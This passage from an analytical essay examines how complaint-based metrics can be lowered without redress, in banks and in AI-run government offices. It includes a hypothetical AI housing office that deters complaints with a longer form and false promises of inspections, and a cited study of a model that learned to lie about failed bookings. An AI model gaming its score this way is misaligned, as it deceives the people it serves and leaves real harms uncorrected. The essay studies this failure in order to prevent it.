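average saving per claim = maximum hassle cost ÷ 4

Suppose California's cap on total waiting lowers the maximum from $30 to $12.

| Maximum hassle cost of reaching a manager | Best limit for the first agent | Average payout | Bank's saving per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $25 | $32.50 | $7.50 |
| $12 | $34 | $37.00 | $3.00 |

The cap raises what customers receive by $4.50 on average, without giving the first agent any new powers. The bank may also decide that a $3 saving doesn't justify a second layer of staff.

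None of this works if the customer can't reach anyone with the authority to pay. She then gets the refusal from a person instead of a bot, and the bank has still complied with the 15-minute limit. That person may still help, for example by telling her how to give written notice of the error, but only because another law attaches consequences to that notice.

The older federal rule on credit card billing errors comes closer to providing redress than any of the four laws and proposals about access, because it sets a deadline for the card issuer to correct the error or explain its refusal. A law on chatbots could borrow from it by requiring the person who answers either to have authority to decide the refund or to pass the case to someone who must decide it in writing.

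### Taking the complaint outside the company

A customer who can't get redress from the company can go to a court, tribunal or regulator. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a Canadian small-claims tribunal, shows how this can work when a bot gives false information. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada refused a refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

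Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it makes it harder for a company to disown its chatbot's promises.

Moffatt had a screenshot, knew what the bot had promised and was willing to pursue a few hundred dollars for more than a year. The case is less help when a bot invents a reason not to pay a customer, because she may never learn that she has a claim. A company can also lose an occasional case like this and still profit from everyone who doesn't bring one.

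Complaining to a regulator takes less effort. The CFPB forwards complaints to financial companies, which generally have 15 days to respond. The company then reports whether it closed the complaint with monetary relief, with some other relief or only with an explanation. These categories are more informative than a chatbot's "resolved" because they distinguish customers who got money from those who got only an explanation. But the company chooses the category, and an explanation can be a correct refusal or a brush-off.

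The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and changed its portal in 2026. Reading each complaint for ten minutes would take 1.1 million hours, so a regulator has good reason to remove duplicates and false claims. But extra steps can also stop valid complaints, and a higher success rate afterwards wouldn't prove that they had stopped only the invalid ones. Suppose 20 of a regulator's 100 complaints end in relief. After it adds a step, it receives 40 complaints, and 12 end in relief. The success rate has risen from 20% to 30%, but eight fewer people get relief.

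### When AI writes the complaint

People increasingly use AI to complain. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the CFPB by late 2024, and the share has probably grown since. Their method compares word patterns across many complaints, so it can't reliably show which ones were written with AI help. Shin and Kim also studied CFPB complaints and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to end in relief. Clearer writing could well be part of the reason, though people who use AI may also be more persistent or have better claims.

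This could remove one barrier to complaining for customers who write poorly or in a second language. It also means more work for whoever receives the complaints. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* is about this problem in public offices, and merchants in China already receive refund claims supported by AI-generated evidence.

The earlier example of 1,000 customers with a valid claim and 80 with a false one shows both effects. When hassle costs ranged up to $80, 500 of the valid claimants and 10 of the false ones persisted. If an AI tool takes over all the effort, everyone claims:

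| | With hassle | With no hassle |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 500 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 10 | 80 |
| Cost of handling them at $8 each | $4,080 | $8,640 |

The bank has more than twice as many claims to handle, and a manager scored on complaints would want to bring back the obstacles. Yet 93% of the claims are valid, and the bank could identify three-quarters of the false ones from the payment records. It could also check those records itself and refund the 1,000 wrong charges before customers or their software had to ask.

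## How far the comparison with government holds

A bank that makes refunds hard to claim harms only its own customers. A government that put software in charge of housing, benefits and taxes could do the same to everyone who depends on it. The argument that it might has five premises:

1. The government judges its automated administration partly by complaint signals.
2. Complaint signals can fall without redress.
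3. Lowering them without redress is often cheaper than providing redress.
4. A strong optimizer, meaning a system that is very good at finding ways to raise its score, will find the cheaper way unless something checks it.
5. The people affected can't easily correct the score.

If all five hold, discontent may fall while its causes remain.

The whole argument seems rare in print, but several authors have made parts of it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared how people respond to failing companies and failing states. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, describe how paperwork and other obstacles keep eligible people from public benefits. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reviews real cases and argues that AI optimises metrics so effectively that it often leads to manipulation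 and gaming. The closest match is a 2013 Chinese newspaper column about human officials.

### An AI housing office

Suppose an AI system runs a city housing office with 10,000 tenants, and the city scores it each month on complaints per 1,000 tenants. In January the heating is broken in 400 homes, and if nothing changes, all 400 tenants will complain in February.

The office can repair a heating system for $500. For $2,000 it can lengthen the complaint form so that tenants have to upload photographs and find the boiler's serial number. 40% of them then give up. It can also send each tenant a soothing reply for $1, promising an inspection that it hasn't booked, and 30% of those who receive it don't complain in February.

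| What the office does | Cost | February complaints per 1,000 tenants | Cost per complaint avoided | Homes without heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 40 | – | 400 |
| Repairs 80 heating systems | $40,000 | 32 | $500 | 320 |
| Lengthens the form | $2,000 | 24 | $12.50 | 400 |
| Sends soothing replies | $400 | 28 | $3.33 | 400 |
| Lengthens the form and sends replies | $2,400 | 16.8 | $10.34 | 400 |

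Only repairs make any homes warmer, but they cost 40 times as much per avoided complaint as the longer form. The office could end up neglecting tenants without planning to, by showing them different versions of the form and keeping whichever version produced the fewest complaints.

The longer form and the soothing replies also make repairs look like worse value. Once the office has used both, only 42% of tenants with broken heating still complain, so a repair prevents 0.42 complaints on average. The cost of preventing a complaint through repairs rises from $500 to about $1,190.

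Scoring the office over a longer period doesn't solve this. Over five winter months, one repair prevents five complaints, at a cost of $100 per complaint. But the longer form also keeps deterring complaints, and its cost drops to $2.50 per complaint.

The city could instead score the office on homes without heating per 1,000 tenants. Repairing 80 systems would lower that figure from 40 to 32, while the form and the replies would not change it. Inspectors could estimate the figure by visiting 1,000 randomly chosen homes, and would expect to find about 40 without heating, give or take 12. The inspectors would have to report to someone other than the housing office. The city could still use complaints to find broken heating, and it could stop the office from changing the form.

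### Officials ranked by petitions

The comparison's first premise is that a government would judge an administration by complaint signals. Companies judge customer service by counting contacts because their software already records them, and public agencies keep similar records. This makes the premise plausible but doesn't establish it. China provides a more direct example than the US, where the tax and Social Security agencies judged their phone lines mainly by access and speed.

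Chinese citizens can bring grievances to a petition system separate from the courts, and many bypass local officials by petitioning in a provincial capital or Beijing. According to CIPE, an American organisation that promotes private enterprise, the central government adopted a policy in 2004 to use the number of grievances from a region to evaluate its officials. Dui Hua, a human rights group, says that a single complaint registered in Beijing could seriously damage a local official's career.

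The national petition office also ranked provinces by their number of "abnormal" petitions, until it reportedly stopped in March 2013. That May, the Communist Party secretary of the city of Hefei proposed monthly rankings of its counties and districts. Leaders of the two with the most petitions would face a disciplinary meeting, and leaders whose area ranked first three months in a row could lose their posts.

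The secretary said the rankings would push officials to solve problems locally. Yao Wenhui, the columnist whose article Dui Hua translated, argued that earlier rankings had done the opposite. Superiors had judged officials by how many petitioners, rather than problems, they "resolved", so officials chased and intercepted petitioners. Some petitioners ended up in illegal jails, labour camps or psychiatric hospitals.

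Yao's account of officials suppressing petitions is evidence for the second premise, that complaint signals can fall without redress. Customer service provides milder examples and better data, such as the apology that persuaded eBay customers to withdraw bad ratings. Yao gave no figures for how many petitions officials suppressed and acknowledged that the rankings were only part of the cause. Most petitions arise from conflicts with local governments, so officials would have reason to block them even if nobody counted them.

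### Beijing's hotline

A government can choose a better score than the number of complaints. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) examines a reform that Beijing's city government began in 2019. An AI system sorts complaints to the city's 12345 hotline and assigns each one to the offices responsible. The city ranks those offices by how quickly they respond, how many complaints they resolve and how satisfied callers are. If one office delays a shared case, all the offices involved can score lower.

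Li and colleagues describe a case from 2020 in which a team assembled within an hour of a resident reporting leaking sewage. Within half a day, the team had cordoned off the hazard and coordinated the replacement of the pipe. They also describe how officials in one district inspected air-conditioner drains in June 2019, before the usual summer complaints. Prevention like this is the best reason not to treat every fall in complaints as suspicious.

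By the end of 2022, the average time to resolve a complaint had fallen from more than 20 days to fewer than five, and the reported resolution rate had reached 97%, though not because the caseload was shrinking. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) records 24.195 million cases for 2024, up 12.9% from the previous year.

These figures need some caution because Li and colleagues had insider access to the reform, and the city produced the success figures, including the rates by which it judges its own officials. Li and colleagues warn that officials may choose quick fixes that close a case within the seven-day limit but leave its cause in place, although they don't count how often this happens. In the housing example, an official might deliver an electric heater without repairing the boiler.

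CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, argues that departments cannot rely on "symbolic compliance" because the city tracks and ranks their results. This argument assumes that officials can't improve those results through symbolic compliance, which is the point in dispute.

Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) are more sceptical in *Mechanical Responsiveness*. They analysed 861 online petitions from a district in another large Chinese city and interviewed 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners, among others. Superiors judge local officials on measures including speed, repeat petitions and public satisfaction. Hu and colleagues conclude that officials mostly try to satisfy their superiors and avoid punishment.

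Questions about rules and procedures, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn, made up 86.2% of the petitions that offices directly addressed. Officials could build a good record by answering such questions while disputes remain unresolved, much as a company's bot can by handling easy returns.

### When avoiding redress is cheaper

The example of the wrong late fee supports the third premise, that avoiding redress is often cheaper than providing it. When a customer gives up, the bank profits unless it loses more than $48 of her future business. A benefits office has no future business to lose, so its budget may gain whenever an eligible person gives up.

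Herd and Moynihan use the term "administrative burdens" for the obstacles people face in dealing with the state, and divide them into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Compliance costs include the time people spend on forms and documents, and psychological costs include the stress of dealing with officials. These two closely resemble the hassle cost of a complaint. Learning costs are different, because a person who doesn't know a benefit exists will neither apply for it nor complain about not getting it.

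If an administrative burden saves a government money, that doesn't prove anyone planned the saving. The Niskanen Center's *How administrative burdens undermine public programs* (2023), a podcast page from a think tank, credits Moynihan and Herd with documenting that officials knowingly impose many burdens. But in a guest post for Moynihan's newsletter, *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access*, the former federal official Jordan Kyle describes another common explanation, "benign neglect", in which burdens can come from small decisions whose effects nobody foresaw.

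The best objection to the third premise is that avoiding redress can be expensive too. Chinese local governments had to pay people to intercept petitioners. A housing office that ignores a leaking pipe may later have to repair a flooded building, but a bank that keeps $40 has no such later expense.

Governments also don't always take the cheaper option. According to a summary of Herd and Moynihan's *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality*, average burdens in American social programmes have fallen over the past 30 years, partly because Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, expanded. But the differences between groups grew, and poorer people still face heavier burdens. An administration could therefore lower the average burden while the people who most need help still face the heaviest ones.

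### What a strong optimizer would find

The evidence from customer service is mixed on the fourth premise, that a strong optimizer will find the easier way. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings learned to lie about failed bookings. But when researchers rewarded another small model for the outcome a company preferred, its rate of lying barely changed. Neither experiment tested a current system with control over a public office.

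El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how it differs from the true goal. The idea is easiest to follow if we write

score = true goal + discrepancy

The housing office's true goal is warm homes, and the discrepancy is anything that raises its score without making homes warmer. It matters how often very large discrepancies occur, which statisticians call the tail of the distribution. Adult height has a short tail because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a long tail because a few people are thousands of times richer than average.

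If the discrepancies are distributed like people's heights, the policies with the best scores will still tend to be good for tenants, but if they are distributed like fortunes, a few policies will have excellent scores almost entirely because of the discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

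This suggests that the fourth premise depends on what the system can change. If the housing office can only change the wording of its letters, the discrepancy may stay small, and repairing the heating may still be the best way to raise the score. But if it can shut down the complaint form, it can get a perfect score while 400 homes are still cold. A city can therefore reduce the danger by limiting what the system can change, as well as by improving how it is scored.

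Another objection is that a strong optimizer might also make redress cheaper, by scheduling repairs better and buying parts at lower prices. But a repair would have to cost less than $12.50 to compete with the longer form in the example, and a new boiler will never cost that little. Correcting a wrong name on a tenancy record, however, might cost the office no more than a soothing reply. The fourth premise is therefore strongest where redress requires money or physical work.

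### Who can correct the score

Customer service supports the fifth premise, at least for individuals: the people affected can't easily correct the score. A customer can't see that the company counted her silence as a success. Callers who dealt only with Social Security's automated system never received the agency's survey. But people with more power can sometimes force a check, as Senator Warren did when she questioned the agency's figures and got an audit.

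*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports how people responded to favourable descriptions of AI in routine government work. In every policy area studied, learning about the efficiency gains raised their trust in government but lowered their sense of control. The study measured feelings, so it doesn't show whether people had lost the power to challenge a decision. A government that tracked only trust would have recorded an improvement and missed the lower sense of control.

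Callers' satisfaction with how Beijing's hotline handles their complaints counts towards officials' scores, so residents can affect the ranking even if they have no say in what it measures. But a bad rating for a street office can't change a policy made at a higher level of government. In autumn 2022, complaints about COVID lockdowns and access to medical care flooded the hotline, and Li and colleagues report that local offices didn't have the capacity to resolve them.

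*Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) argues that the system increases pressure on frontline staff and creates "responsibility without accountability for the central government". A tenant who complains might get a repair clerk punished but have no way to get the repair budget increased.

### Leaving and speaking up

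Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving, for example by moving to another bank. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, for example by complaining or protesting. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Most of Hirschman's book was about consumers, and *The Essential Hirschman*, a collection of his writings, describes the book's implications for the state as unclear.

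Citizens usually can't leave as easily as customers, which makes the problem worse in government. A bank loses money when a customer closes her account, but a housing office with a long waiting list can replace a tenant who moves out. If the tenant left because the heating was broken, the office's complaint score may even improve until the next tenant notices the problem.

But easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service remained poor even though businesses could send their goods by truck. The customers most likely to fight for better service switched to trucks, and public money protected the railway from the loss of revenue. Similarly, if wealthy residents buy private healthcare or schooling, the public service loses some of the people best able to demand improvements.

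Citizens who all depend on one service could therefore be a more effective pressure group than a bank's customers. This advantage disappears if the administration makes complaining harder, and a score based on complaints rewards the administration for doing so.

### Contentment as the goal

A bank calms customers only to make a profit, so if they later leave, its managers have a financial reason to find out why. The political case is worse because a government may want contentment for its own sake.

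Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens' Emotions* describes a hotline that classified callers by mood. It recorded 81,124 (about 88%) as "mild", 5,864 as "gloomy", 4,885 as "irritated" and 541 as "out of control". A supervisor treated this as a sign that residents were satisfied with the hotline, but a mild caller may just be polite or may have stopped expecting help.

If the goal is to keep people calm, measuring their feelings more accurately won't stop a system from pacifying them. The soothing reply in the housing example would score well because it did make tenants calmer. The city would have to decide that warm homes matter more than calm tenants before it could choose a better score.

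Even a government that mainly wants stability has a reason to keep hearing complaints. *What the Party Wanted to Know* (Dimitrov, 2014) uses archives from communist Bulgaria to study how its leaders learned about public opinion. The leaders valued citizens' complaints because these helped them find failures in carrying out policy, track corruption and judge how far people trusted the regime. Leaders lose that information if they reward local officials for keeping complaints down.

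The lack of a profit motive also helps somewhat. A housing official who avoids a $500 repair doesn't usually keep the money, although a manager may gain from staying within budget.

### When people disagree about the remedy

An auditor can check payment records to find out whether the bank owes our customer $40. Many political grievances can't be settled from records, because people disagree about what the government should be trying to achieve. Suppose a city wants to build a homeless shelter, and neighbours complain about the location. Moving it would satisfy them but might leave homeless people further from hospitals and jobs.

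This makes the political case worse in one respect, since a city can't calculate a remedy rate for such complaints. It also makes unresolved complaints weaker evidence of bad government. A council that hears the neighbours, votes to build the shelter and explains why has given them something like a reasoned refusal. Even if they stay angry for years, that doesn't show that the council owed them a different decision.

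Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, make a case for formal goals using the example of a government that uses AI to design a tax policy to reduce economic inequality. The government would have to state that aim explicitly, which would let the public examine and debate it, whereas human officials can leave their priorities vague.

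By this reasoning, an AI housing office could be easier to challenge than a human one. If the city publishes the score, tenants can see that it counts complaints and ask why it doesn't count cold homes. That would weaken the fifth premise, but only if tenants can persuade the city to change the score.

### Courts, elections and protest

Courts, regulators and journalists are independent of a bank. The laws on chatbots and credit card errors work, where they do, because someone other than the company can enforce them. A government may control the bodies that check it, and the problem is then worse than it is with a company. The Chinese petition rankings show how a check inside a government can fail. Petitioners went to Beijing because they hoped higher officials would overrule local ones, and the rankings gave local officials a reason to stop them from getting there.

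Government checks can be useful without being completely separate from the agencies they examine. The inspectors general who audited the US tax and Social Security agencies belong to the same government, yet they published figures that made the agencies' headline numbers look worse. But an auditor who can only recommend changes has limited power. The tax agency, for example, refused to publicise the fuller phone figures.

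Free and fair elections make the political case better. They give people who never filed a complaint a way to register discontent, and the housing office can't reduce the number of votes against the mayor by lengthening its form. But a vote is a crude signal. It may come only once every four years, and a tenant has to weigh her broken heating against schools, taxes and everything else the mayor has done. If the office has persuaded her that a repair is coming, she may vote for the mayor anyway.

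Protest can come sooner and make a specific grievance visible. But officials may treat protests as another number to reduce, as in Hefei, where the proposed rankings also counted group petitions. Hu and colleagues warn that performative responses can build resentment and eventually make people withdraw from politics. Complaints and protests could then both fall because people had stopped expecting either to work.

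Dimitrov found that Bulgaria's communist leaders learned about public opinion mainly through complaints rather than elections. A government without competitive elections is harmed more when its offices learn to suppress complaints, because it has fewer other ways to find out what has gone wrong.
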